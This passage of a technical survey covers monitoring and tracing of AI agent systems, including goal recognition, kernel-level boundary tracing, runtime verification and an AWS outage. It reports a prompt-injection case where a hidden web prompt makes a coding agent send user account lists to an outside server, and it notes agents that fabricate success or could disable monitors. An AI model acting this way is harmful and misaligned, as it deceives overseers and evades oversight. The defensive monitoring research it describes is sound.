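A trace follows calls, but agents also influence each other through databases, files and memory. Lamport described a similar gap in 1978. In his example, someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The first request influenced the second, but the computers have no record of the phone call that connected them.

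A scheduled job refreshed the ledger copy at second 0. That job has its own trace, so the refresh doesn't appear in the trace of the customer's request. OpenTelemetry partly solves this with span links, which connect spans in different traces. The refresh job could save its span ID with the copy, and each later read could link back to it. The operator could then follow the link from span F to the refresh and see that the data was 35 seconds old.

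This works only for data that was written, and the double refund also depended on a missing record. The bank's first payment never reached the ledger copy, so there is no event to link to. A note in an agent's memory file is easier to trace if the file stores the ID of the run that wrote it. Without that ID, a trace of the second refund could show that the planning agent read "the bank often times out without paying", but not which run last month wrote the note.

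### Errors that surface later, or not at all

An error may appear in a trace long after the step that caused it. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent operations, note that many agents handle long tasks by keeping only their most recent history, which can remove important early instructions. An agent might lose the rule "never pay twice" at step 20 and break it at step 300. The trace would show a payment at step 300 and nothing unusual at step 20.

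Siddharth and colleagues ran into a fault of this sort. One of their agents used a Llama model through a service whose formatting made the model ignore its tool results whenever the prompt included a system message, so the agent repeated the same tool call until it reached its step limit. The model had worked normally behind a different service. A trace would show a series of successful calls with an error at the end. The repetition is a good clue that something went wrong, but the cause was in how the service prepared the model's input, a step that has no span of its own.

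Some wrong results never produce an error. The charting agent in the same system prompted its model not to wrap output in a marked code block, but used a program that could read only output wrapped that way. Newer models followed the prompt, so the agent produced no charts, but its responses still registered as successful at the network level. An earlier evaluation of the system had counted such responses as successes. Siddharth and colleagues found the defect only when they scored the results themselves.

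Wang and colleagues also distinguish finishing a task from succeeding at it. A coding agent may finish a program that still has bugs, and an agent investigating an outage may stop too soon even though no step failed. Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and give it more access as it proves reliable. That advice is reasonable as long as reviewers also check the results, since the expense agent that mistook a sightseeing tour for a conference activity completed every step.

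Traces can expose false claims in an agent's own reports. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) warns that capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or hide signs of failure. The harness, not the model, normally writes the spans for tool calls, so a false claim about a call has no matching span.

### Choosing what counts as one piece of work

A web request is convenient to trace because it has a clear beginning and end and usually a single purpose. An agent's work is harder to divide. Steinder and Franke observe that nobody knows in advance how long an agent's loop will run or which path it will take, and that loops nest because one agent's action is another's input. They argue that developers settled on stable building blocks for single computers and then for cloud services, but not yet for agents.

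OpenTelemetry's conventions include identifiers for conversations and traces, but neither reliably matches the unit of work an operator cares about, such as a single refund. A planning agent may handle 40 refunds in one conversation, and one refund may span two conversations and several traces if the customer writes back the next day. If that refund were paid twice and each payment appeared in a separate trace, neither trace would look wrong.

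For the shop, the natural unit is the refund. If every related span carried the refund's reference number, the operator could gather everything about that refund, whichever conversation or trace it came from. But the developers would have to know beforehand what people will ask about. A coding agent that spends six hours improving "the website" has no such number, and somebody would have to decide where one piece of work ends and the next begins.

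### Sampling and storage

Recording every request can slow a system down and fill its disks. In Google's tests, tracing every request made web search about 16% slower on average, while tracing 1 in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, used that lower rate. Even with sampling, Dapper collected more than a terabyte of data a day.

Sampling 1 in 1,024 requests is enough to find out which service is usually slow, but poor for explaining a particular failure. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests a day and mistakenly issues a refund twice in 10 of them. At that rate, Dapper would keep a trace of a double refund about once every 100 days, and the operator would almost never have the trace for a refund that a customer had complained about.

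The alternative is to decide whether to keep a trace after the request has finished. A shop could keep every trace that contains an error and a small share of the rest. This would keep the trace of the double refund, because the first call to the bank timed out, but would usually discard the trace of the sightseeing claim. The trace store also has to hold all the spans until the request ends, which is harder when an agent works for hours. Deciding at the start takes fewer resources, but the facts available then, such as the provider and the model, don't show whether the run will go wrong.

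Storage is a bigger concern than speed when tracing language-model agents, because a model call already takes far longer than writing a span. Most of the space goes to text, since saving every prompt in full means saving the same history repeatedly. If each of n calls adds k tokens, the saved prompts total k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. With 200 calls adding 1,000 tokens each, the final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the saved prompts total 20.1 million, about 100 times as much. Storing only the new part of each prompt avoids nearly all of this storage, provided that the log also records any point where the harness shortened the history.

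Siddharth and colleagues use one of their agents to reduce the number of stored traces. The agent weighs storage cost against lost detail and asks the user before applying a policy. It completed 22 of 30 simulated tasks. In the nine cases where it went ahead with a policy, it chose the best sampling method five times. That is a weak record for a decision that can permanently delete evidence, so it makes sense for the agent to ask the user first.

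### Private data in prompts

Partly for privacy, Dapper recorded the names of remote calls but not their contents unless a developer chose to add them. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions similarly leave instructions, messages and tool arguments out of the trace unless the operator chooses to include them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, all tracing is off until the user enables it.

Holloran gives three reasons for leaving prompts out: they contain users' personal data, they can exceed the size limits of tracing tools, and a tracing supplier may have looser access controls than the company's own database. These are good reasons, but with content turned off, span G in the refund trace would not include the message "no refund".

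One way to keep the text and still protect it is to upload it to separate storage in production, which Holloran says the specification suggests. AGNTCY describes another, in which a program between the agents and the store removes sensitive fields. For the refund, that program could replace the customer's name with a code and keep the amount, the refund number and the agents' messages. Removing text automatically is less reliable when private details appear in the middle of a sentence, so access to the stored text still needs strict limits.

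### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other rules, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

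The Act doesn't require traces or, for most systems, specify which fields to record. Keeping only 1 request in 1,024 would probably fall short of its aims, though, since most risky events would go unrecorded. The shop's refund agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that decided who could buy on credit might.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators of high-risk systems need to check which dates apply to them.

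## Inferring what agents are doing from outside

Most of the records described so far come from recording code that someone added to an agent or to the software around it. An operator who can't change the agents can still watch their actions and infer what they are trying to do. If the payment agent looks up an order, calls the bank and marks the order as refunded, an observer who can't see its goals can guess that it was making a refund. Researchers call this plan recognition, or goal recognition when the observer wants only the goal.

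### Overhearing a team

*Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) presents Overseer, a program that follows a team of agents by picking up the messages they send one another. The team of 11 to 20 agents carried out a simulated helicopter evacuation of civilians. Four research groups had built the agents separately, before anyone planned to combine them, and the agents ran on machines far apart. In trial runs, people in different US states sometimes had to phone one another to find out whether the system was working.

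An alternative is report-based monitoring, in which every agent regularly sends its state to the monitor. Kaminka and colleagues estimated how many messages each method would need for 11 agents over 15 minutes.

| Method | Messages in one run |
|---|---|
| Each agent reports its state at regular intervals | About 50,000 |
| Each agent reports whenever it starts or ends a plan | About 2,000 |
| The monitor overhears routine messages | About 100, all of which the agents send anyway |

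Reports would also have required changes to agents already running in several laboratories, and more changes whenever the operators wanted to know something new.

### From a few messages to the state of the team

Overseer needs a plan library, which lists the plans the agents may follow. The evacuation library had about 40 team plans. It showed which plans were parts of others, in what order they could occur and which subteam carried out each one. It needed only the names of the steps, not the code behind them. The developers had already written this description to coordinate the agents, so they didn't have to write a separate one for monitoring.

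For each plan, Overseer keeps a probability that the team is currently carrying it out. It assumes that the agents are truthful, so a message announcing the start of a plan settles that the plan has started. Some ambiguity remains. "Land troops" appears twice in the library, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off, and the message doesn't specify which. Overseer weighs each candidate step X by the steps W that could have come before it:

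belief in X ∝ Σ b(W) × π(W→X) × μ(W→X)

Here b(W) is the probability that the agent has finished W but not started anything else, π is how often X follows W, and μ is how often agents announce that change. The sum runs over every possible W.

Between messages, Overseer estimates progress from the average length of each plan. Suppose a flight lasts 60 seconds on average. Overseer gives an ongoing flight the same chance of ending in every second, so after 60 seconds the chance that it is over is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. But if the team always announces the end of a flight, a minute of silence means that the helicopters are still flying. Overseer can use silence as evidence because it recorded which steps the agents announced in an earlier run.

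The agents sent only about one message for every 20 changes of state. When Kaminka and colleagues tracked each agent separately, using its own messages and the average durations, they identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time.

Overseer therefore also assumes that the team is coherent, meaning that agents assigned to a joint plan carry it out together. This rules out nearly all combinations of plans. If each of 11 agents could be in any of 40 plans, there would be 40¹¹ combinations (about 4 × 10¹⁷), but only 40 of them have every agent in the same plan. Coherence also lets one message update the estimate for every agent. When one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations, Overseer infers that the other transport helicopters have too. It also infers that the escorts have begun their part of the landing manoeuvre, because transport operations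 are part of that shared manoeuvre.

### How accurate Overseer was

The coherence assumption alone raised accuracy by only 15 to 30 percentage points. Adding the average durations and the message predictions produced most of the improvement. With all three, Overseer's most likely hypothesis was correct 84% of the time on average, ranging from 72% to 97% over ten runs with 22 to 45 checks in each. Five people new to the task, who had the same messages and plan library, averaged about 60%. Overseer also beat a human expert in two of three runs, but the expert did much better in the third. That expert was Kaminka, so this comparison involves only one person, who knew the system unusually well.

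Losing messages reduced Overseer's accuracy only moderately. When the researchers hid a random 10% of messages in three of the runs, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points in two of them and by slightly more than 10 in the third.

Failures in the agents themselves caused more trouble. In two runs with more crashes than usual, the message predictions were much less useful because they came from a successful run and did not cover the messages agents send while recovering. This is a serious weakness because operators most need a monitor when something has gone wrong.

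Because it assumes coherence, the efficient version of Overseer also cannot represent a team whose members are pursuing different joint plans. Extra checks can detect many such disagreements, but an operator would also want to know which agent was still working on a cancelled order. The double refund involved no such disagreement. If the library allowed a second payment after a failed check, Overseer would correctly follow a team that paid, checked and paid again, and the operator would see nothing wrong.

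### When agents can report

Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, chose report-based monitoring for two other kinds of team: an army operation with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and a few cooperating robots. These agents already reported their state or could easily start doing so, for example with a GPS device, and the network could carry the traffic.

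Their monitor had the opposite problem to Overseer's, receiving far more information than a commander could read. It compared each report with the plan and estimated the value of an alert based on whether the news could affect a decision and whether it was worth interrupting the user. By default, it raised an alert only when a unit was at least 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late. After warning that a unit might fire on its own side, it held back similar warnings about that unit for two minutes.

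In a 90-minute simulated battle, the system received more than 45,000 events and gave the battalion commander 73 alerts. It produced alerts within two seconds of receiving new information. Wilkins and colleagues and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unnecessary and that the system had missed no important situation. The people making these judgements were involved in the project, and Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that experts may differ about what deserves an alert.

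The two systems also use a plan differently. Overseer uses it to infer what the agents are doing, whereas the army monitor already receives reports of this and uses the plan to decide which reports matter. The army monitor handles departures from the plan better, since it checks for problems such as a unit in the wrong place. It can also respond to missing reports. The robot version sends an alert if a robot has not reported for five seconds, which often revealed a hardware or network fault.

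Bandwidth is a weaker objection to reports today, because an agent's harness can emit spans with little overhead. But language-model agents often have no fixed plan to compare the reports with. They also write and run programs that emit no reports.

### Recording at the boundary

AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, records an agent's interactions with the network and with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Agent software changes every few weeks, but an agent on a Linux machine still has to go through the kernel to open a file or start a program, and through the network to reach a model on another machine. Zheng and colleagues call recording at these two points boundary tracing. AgentSight does it with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

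The tool works in four steps:

1. Read the model traffic. Prompts and replies cross the network encrypted, so AgentSight attaches to the functions in the encryption library that the agent calls. There it can copy the text before encryption and after decryption.
2. Record system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to another machine. AgentSight follows every process the agent starts, and every process those start, and discards events from the rest of the machine.
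3. Link each model reply to the events it led to, using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the event.
4. Give the combined record to another language model, which looks for signs of an attack or a fault and explains them.

In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led it to read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. In another test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments. The second model identified the loop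 and the tool error behind it. The remaining test was the one with six coding agents and locked files.

These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how many harmless runs it would flag. The links in the third step are informed guesses. If two replies arrive within half a second and both mention the same file, the clues may not show which reply led to a change in that file.

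### Following causes through files

Because of its time limit and its focus on the agent's own processes, AgentSight can miss actions that an agent sets up to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that adds a malicious script to the machine's schedule of hourly jobs. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The agent may have stopped long before, and the scheduler is not one of its processes, so AgentSight records neither the script running nor the connection.

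AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a label inside the kernel. The label passes to any process the agent starts and any file those processes write, then to any process that later opens the file. It can also pass between processes over network connections. In the scheduler attack, the script file carried the label, so the tool could trace the connection back to the conversation where the agent wrote the script. In a second test, one session planted a harmful instruction in a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

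*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows causes through files, but it leaves out the model traffic and doesn't try to infer what the agent intended. It marks the agent's processes, the files they write and any process that reads those files. In a scripted test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. Agent-Warden reproduced the expected causal chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, with each of two ways of storing the marks. Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports, had no record of the later read.

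Ordinary traces can link a file's writer to a later reader only if the writer saved an identifier. Here the kernel links them, so neither program has to do anything extra.

The added running time is small for all three tools.

| Tool | What it records | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model traffic and system events | 0.4% to 4.9% in its developers' tests; 1.7% to 4.5% in tests by Bao and colleagues |
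| AgentLoupe | The same, with labels on files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and ordinary files only | 0.2% to 3.5% |

The AgentSight and AgentLoupe figures come from a coding agent doing three tasks, each run three to five times. Agent-Warden's figures come from an artificial workload of process and file operations, so they don't show that Agent-Warden would be faster on the same tasks.

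Labels can link an agent to programs that never used its data. If an agent adds one line to the shop's ledger file, every program that later opens the file inherits the agent's label, even if it never uses that line. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label at each independent prompt, but they have not measured how many links are false or missing, so their description of the links as "definitive" is too strong. Cui and colleagues more cautiously call their links conservative associations, which may not reflect any actual use of the data. Their tool also misses some ways of reading and writing files, and it loses its marks when the machine restarts.

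### Why actions leave goals uncertain

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions has to be interpreted. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard goal recognition problem. The observer knows the possible actions, the starting situation and a list of candidate goals. The observer then sees some of the agent's actions, in order, and has to pick the most likely goal.

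One well-established method uses landmarks, which are actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. Each goal's score is the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. Suppose a refund requires looking up the order, calling the bank and recording the refund, while a bank connection test requires calling the bank and cancelling the payment. An observer who sees only the call to the bank would score the refund at 1/3 and the test at 1/2, and pick the test. Once the observer has also seen the lookup and the recording, the refund scores 3/3 and the observer picks it instead.

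Gusmão and colleagues compared this method with language models on four kinds of planning puzzle, with an average of about 14 candidate goals per problem. They counted an answer as correct if the method ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
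| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead when few actions were available is partly an effect of the scoring, because it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o barely improved with ten times the evidence, which suggests that it relied on which goals seemed generally plausible. The models' explanations also sometimes contradicted their own scores. AgentSight uses a language model to interpret its records, so these results are a reason to check that model's verdicts against the recorded events. Newer models may do better, and the tested models had to give their scores before writing any reasoning.

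Inferring a real agent's goal is harder than solving these puzzles. The puzzles came with a list of possible goals that always included the true one, and every agent was following a plan that would achieve its goal. An operator has no such list, and even a complete record may fit several goals. For example, "get £80 to the customer" and "close this request as fast as possible" could both lead the planning agent to order a second payment. An operator can tell these goals apart only in situations where they call for different actions, such as when waiting an hour would prevent a double payment.

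If a language-model agent invents a step that is missing from Overseer's plan library, no plan there will match it. The operator can still learn from the mismatch, as with the army unit in the wrong place, but only that the agent is doing something unexpected.

Observers can also infer less when they can't read all of the text. Overseer assumes that nobody encrypts the team's messages. AgentSight can read encrypted traffic only if its developers have found the right functions to attach to. Even then, it couldn't read any reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted separately. The text it can read may also misstate why the agent acted.

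### A record the agent doesn't write

The main advantage of watching from outside is that the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. Overseer has this advantage only in part because, although its agents don't report to the monitor, it assumes that what they tell one another is true. An agent that misled its teammates would therefore cause errors in Overseer's inferences too. Kaminka and colleagues considered this assumption acceptable because one operator ran both the team and the monitor. The assumption is much riskier for language-model agents, which can claim to have done checks they never made.

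Kernel records are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. An agent can leave a file transfer out of its summary, but the transfer still has to go through the kernel. Boundary tracing is therefore especially useful for checking an agent's claims, even when its goals remain unclear.

Zheng and colleagues go further and call these boundaries "tamper-proof", which holds only while the agent lacks control of the machine. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy. An agent with full administrator rights could switch the monitor off or delete its records. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed did not show that tampering with their traces was detectable. Operators would do well to withhold those rights and send the records to another machine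 as they are made.

For the double refund, boundary tracing on the shop's own machines could capture both requests to the bank and the message "no refund" in the prompt before the second request. It could not show that the first £80 had gone out, and neither could a trace without the bank's spans.

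## Behaviour that no single agent explains

Late on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Many other services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, depend on it, and some did not recover until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to unlucky timing between automated components. These were conventional programs, not AI, and their rules are simple enough to set out in full.

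### An empty address record

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of numeric addresses. A component called the Planner watches the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many machines, and regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to them. Components called Enactors copy these plans into the live DNS records. AWS ran three Enactors in separate locations, independently of one another, so that updates would continue if one of them failed. On the night of the outage, two of them interfered with each other:

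1. One Enactor (call it the slow one) picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan already in place. Enactors make this check only once, before they start.
2. The slow Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. Another Enactor (the fast one) took one of these and quickly applied it to every DynamoDB record.
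4. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The record lost all its addresses at once, and the resulting inconsistency stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

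Engineers had to repair the record by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began. Each of these programs acted on information that played a part similar to a BDI agent's beliefs, though none had beliefs in that sense.

| Component | What it was trying to do | What it "believed" | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Keep the plans up to date | How healthy and how busy the load balancers were | Nothing suggests otherwise |
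| Slow Enactor | Apply its plan to every record | "My plan is newer than the one in place" | Yes when it checked, no when it wrote |
| Fast Enactor | Apply a recent plan and delete very old ones | "This plan is many generations old" | Yes, but the plan was in use |

Together, these accounts nearly explain the outage. The slow Enactor's outdated check is an obvious fault, much like the old ledger copy in the double refund. But the accounts omit the order in which the two Enactors wrote to the record, and the fact that deleting a plan empties any record that uses it. Adding these two facts completes the explanation of the empty record. If the slow Enactor had reached the main record slightly before the fast one, the fast one would have overwritten the old plan and the clean-up would have done no harm.

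The damage then spread to the system that manages the virtual servers AWS rents out. This system keeps a lease on each physical machine the servers run on by checking in with it every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to run out. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back in the queue. Retrying works well for one machine, but retrying for a whole region at once kept the system from making progress. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

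Later that morning, new servers went into service before they had received their network settings. Health checks on healthy equipment alternately failed and passed, so the load balancing service kept removing the equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and guard against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to slow incoming work when queues grow. These limits reduce the harm a component can do when its information is wrong, but they don't improve that information.

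### One explainer for each component

*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposes a way to question systems made of several parts. Each component gets a "black box" that records what the component did, and an explainer suited to how the component works. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes them to the relevant explainers and hides the system's internal structure.

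In Winikoff's example, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The system answers that another car was close behind and that no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks further questions about the second reason and learns that the image-processing module had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because of the packages the person was carrying.

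A decision like this can involve several components. The sensing component may detect an obstacle but rule out stopping because of the car behind. A rule-based component then rules out changing lanes, and a planner selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. Explaining the whole decision therefore depends on links between components. If the planner relied on the image processor's output, the planner's answer has to refer to the image processor so that the interface can send the next question there.

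This would work for part of the AWS outage. If someone asked why the record was empty, the fast Enactor's explainer could answer that the Enactor had deleted an old plan. The next question would be why the record was using an old plan, and here the interface would need a link to the slow Enactor. But the Enactors affected each other through the DNS record, which wouldn't have an explainer unless somebody had treated it as a component. Winikoff leaves open the related problem of what happens when no single component is responsible, for example because several agents are following a protocol.

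### Adding the environment, the organisation and interaction

Yan, Burattini and colleagues argue in *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* that explaining individual agents is not enough, and object that Winikoff's explanations still depend on them. They extend their three-level framework for single agents to cover three more subjects. The environment is the set of shared non-agent resources, such as a database or an auction. The organisation covers groups, roles and norms, which are rules about who must do what. Interaction covers the messages, actions and observations that connect the agents, the environment and the organisation.

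In the paper's example, a man called Giacomo wants to build a house. An agent acting for him runs auctions for eight jobs, including laying the floors and painting, and agents for five companies bid. The winners then take on roles in an organisation, whose norms make sure they do the jobs in the right order and on time. The paper gives sample questions and answers for each subject, paraphrased here.

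| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Why did company E lay the floors? | It had the goal of getting the floors laid |
| Environment | Why did the current bid in the floor auction change? | Somebody placed a bid |
| Organisation | Why was the bricklayer's duty to lay the floors not yet active? | Nobody had finished preparing the site |
| Interaction | Why did the organisation tell company E that it had to lay the floors? | Company E had bid in the floor auction |

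The organisation answer is the most useful because it identifies what was holding up the work, which company E's own goals might not. The interaction answer is weaker because other companies may also have bid, so it doesn't explain why company E had the duty. Another of the paper's examples explains this better by including a rule that winning the auction counts as taking on the role of bricklayer.

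In the AWS outage, the DNS record would belong to the environment. A log of everything done to it would show that the slow Enactor had replaced a new plan with an old one, and that the clean-up had then deleted the old one. The Enactors' own accounts lack this link. Winikoff's design could also supply it if the DNS record had its own black box, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear. Yan and colleagues are right that somebody has to record the shared resources, because a developer who lists only the agents is likely to forget them.

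The proposal by Yan and colleagues is still mostly a design. They list the events to log and show how to translate some of them into plainer terms, but they describe the implementation and the customer-level explanations as ongoing work. Some of the suggested explanations would not help anyone. One rule is to explain each event by the start of whatever it belongs to, so the reason given for company E's duty to lay the floors is that somebody created the building scheme.

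Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why explanations of components don't add up to an explanation of a system built on language models:

- They come in forms that nobody can compare directly, such as highlighted pixels for an image model and a list of actions for a tool.
- An error may surface several steps later, in another component.
- When a system handles many requests at once, a failure can leave thousands of separate explanations to sort through.

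They also explain why SHAP, a popular scoring method, doesn't help. SHAP estimates how much each part contributes by comparing combinations of parts, which assumes the system still does something when parts are missing. Suppose a refund needs all three of the shop's agents. Seven of the eight combinations then produce nothing, so SHAP gives each agent a third of the credit, however well or badly it did its job.

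### Describing an organisation without describing minds

Describing a system by its organisation is an idea much older than language-model agents. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel argued for it in *From Agents to Organizations* (2003) because of problems with the agent-centred platforms of the time, where any agent could contact any other and each had to decide for itself whom to deal with. They cite earlier work by Jennings, who found that this makes interactions unpredictable and makes it extremely hard to predict the behaviour of the whole system from its parts.

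The remedy that Ferber and colleagues proposed was to place agents in groups and give them roles. One of the rules reads:

x sends a message to y ⇒ some group has both x and y as members

An operator can check the rule from outside with a list of members, a log of messages and software that watches for breaches, because the rule doesn't mention beliefs. But it would not have prevented the AWS outage, because the Enactors interfered with each other through a shared record, not messages.

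### Checking messages against rules

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal statement of what it should do. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) adds it to the JaCaMo platform. One component copies every message between agents, and another passes the copies to a monitor that checks them against the rules. If a message breaks a rule, the software can add a belief to a special agent, which then warns the agents involved.

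The rules describe messages by their fields. The pattern {sender: user, receiver: assistant} matches any message that has those two values, whatever else it contains. A rule combines patterns, for example by requiring one to follow another or allowing repetition. Rules can also contain variables, so if the first message goes from Alice to Bob, a rule can require the next one to go from Bob to Alice without naming either of them in advance.

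Engelmann and colleagues tried this on a system that helps staff allocate hospital beds. One rule stops the user from changing the subject after asking the assistant to validate a proposed allocation. In simplified form, it requires:

(validation request → any messages between agents → answer to the user), repeated

Here is how the monitor would handle an invented conversation.

| Message | What the monitor is waiting for | Verdict |
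|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to validate an allocation | A request | Allowed |
| The assistant asks the validator to check it | An answer to the user | Allowed |
| The user asks about a different patient | An answer to the user | Rule broken |

Each agent could check for this itself, but Engelmann and colleagues prefer to keep such checks out of the agents' own plans so that the plans stay simpler. The shop could do the same for the double refund, with a rule that nobody may order a second payment for refund r until the bank confirms that it did not make the first. The monitor would receive the first order, then the report of "no refund" from the ledger copy, not the bank. It would therefore flag the second order at second 36, before any more money moved. The rule doesn't depend on the planning agent's beliefs, so it would work equally well for a BDI agent and a language model.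 But somebody would have to anticipate double payments, and the alarm would not explain why the agent broke the rule.

Norms add deadlines and responsibilities. In Giacomo's house, company E had to lay the floors by 20 February 2026 and did so on 25 February. A record of the company's goals could show a success, but the organisation's record shows an unfulfilled obligation. Woodgate and colleagues note that departures from a norm can also help people choose which cause to cite. Many things affected when Giacomo's house was finished, but people will mention the floors because they were late.

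Checking rules usually takes little computing time. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports that in experiments with a related rule language, checking time mostly grew in proportion to the length of the record. Systems spread over several machines are harder to check because there may be no single ordered record. Each machine has its own log, and the logs comply if some way of merging them fits the protocol. Two logs of 10 messages each can merge in up to 184,756 ways. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) reduces the work by turning the protocol into a small checker for each machine. Each checker is reusable, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the local log.

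### Summarising what a team did together

Rules catch behaviour that somebody has already prohibited. An operator may also want to know what a team of agents normally does, especially if nobody wrote its plans. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams that learned by trial and error, in which each agent acts only on what it can observe nearby.

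Their method turns one run into a diagram with a box for each task and arrows showing which tasks came before others. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps to rescue a victim, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same rescue. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Take robot 1's tasks in order, and draw an arrow from "clear rubble" to "rescue victim".
2. Take robot 2's tasks. "Put out fire" is new, so it gets its own box. "Rescue victim" already has one, so add robot 2's name to it and draw an arrow from "put out fire".
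3. Remove any arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes unnecessary. Here there are none.

The diagram shows that the robots cooperated on the rescue and that both earlier tasks came first. It doesn't show whether the rubble or the fire came first, because that order can't be determined from either robot's record. In Lamport's terms, the two tasks were concurrent. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks and never contradicts their order.

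When looking at agents one at a time, it is easy to assume that their most likely individual choices usually occur together. Such diagrams can prevent this mistake. Suppose each of two robots goes to the east room in 60% of runs, but both go there in only 20%. A display of each robot's most likely choice would show both going east, although they usually split up.

Users can also ask when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. The software compares many simulated runs to find the conditions that distinguish runs in which the agents completed the task. If the order of two tasks is unclear, the answer uses "may", for example by stating that agents 2 and 4 must finish task A first and may need to finish task B.

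In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about a team of agents, once with this joint summary and once with separate graphs for each agent. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the summary and 3.1 with the graphs, but rated the summary higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. In the second study, 21 people used the answers to predict what agents would do. They did significantly better with the new method than with merged single-agent explanations on all three types of question, and rated it higher on all seven measures.

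This is the most direct evidence here that people learn things from a joint account that they don't learn from separate individual accounts. But it comes from small groups recruited through university mailing lists, and from teams in simple simulated worlds. Participants predicted normal behaviour and did not have to diagnose a fault. The method can also produce answers too vague to use. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no definite conditions and 153 possible ones.

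### Herding among language-model agents

Language-model agents can influence one another without anyone planning it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent chose four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each of 13 models had one "world" in which agents chose independently and 16 in which they could see how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of those 16, the most popular songs were also listed first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

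For every model, the worlds with visible counts ended up with different hits, even though all the counts started at zero. A song's success among the first 30 agents usually predicted its later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the list was in random order, and for all 13 when it was sorted by popularity.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the choices had moved from independent judgement with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

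D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

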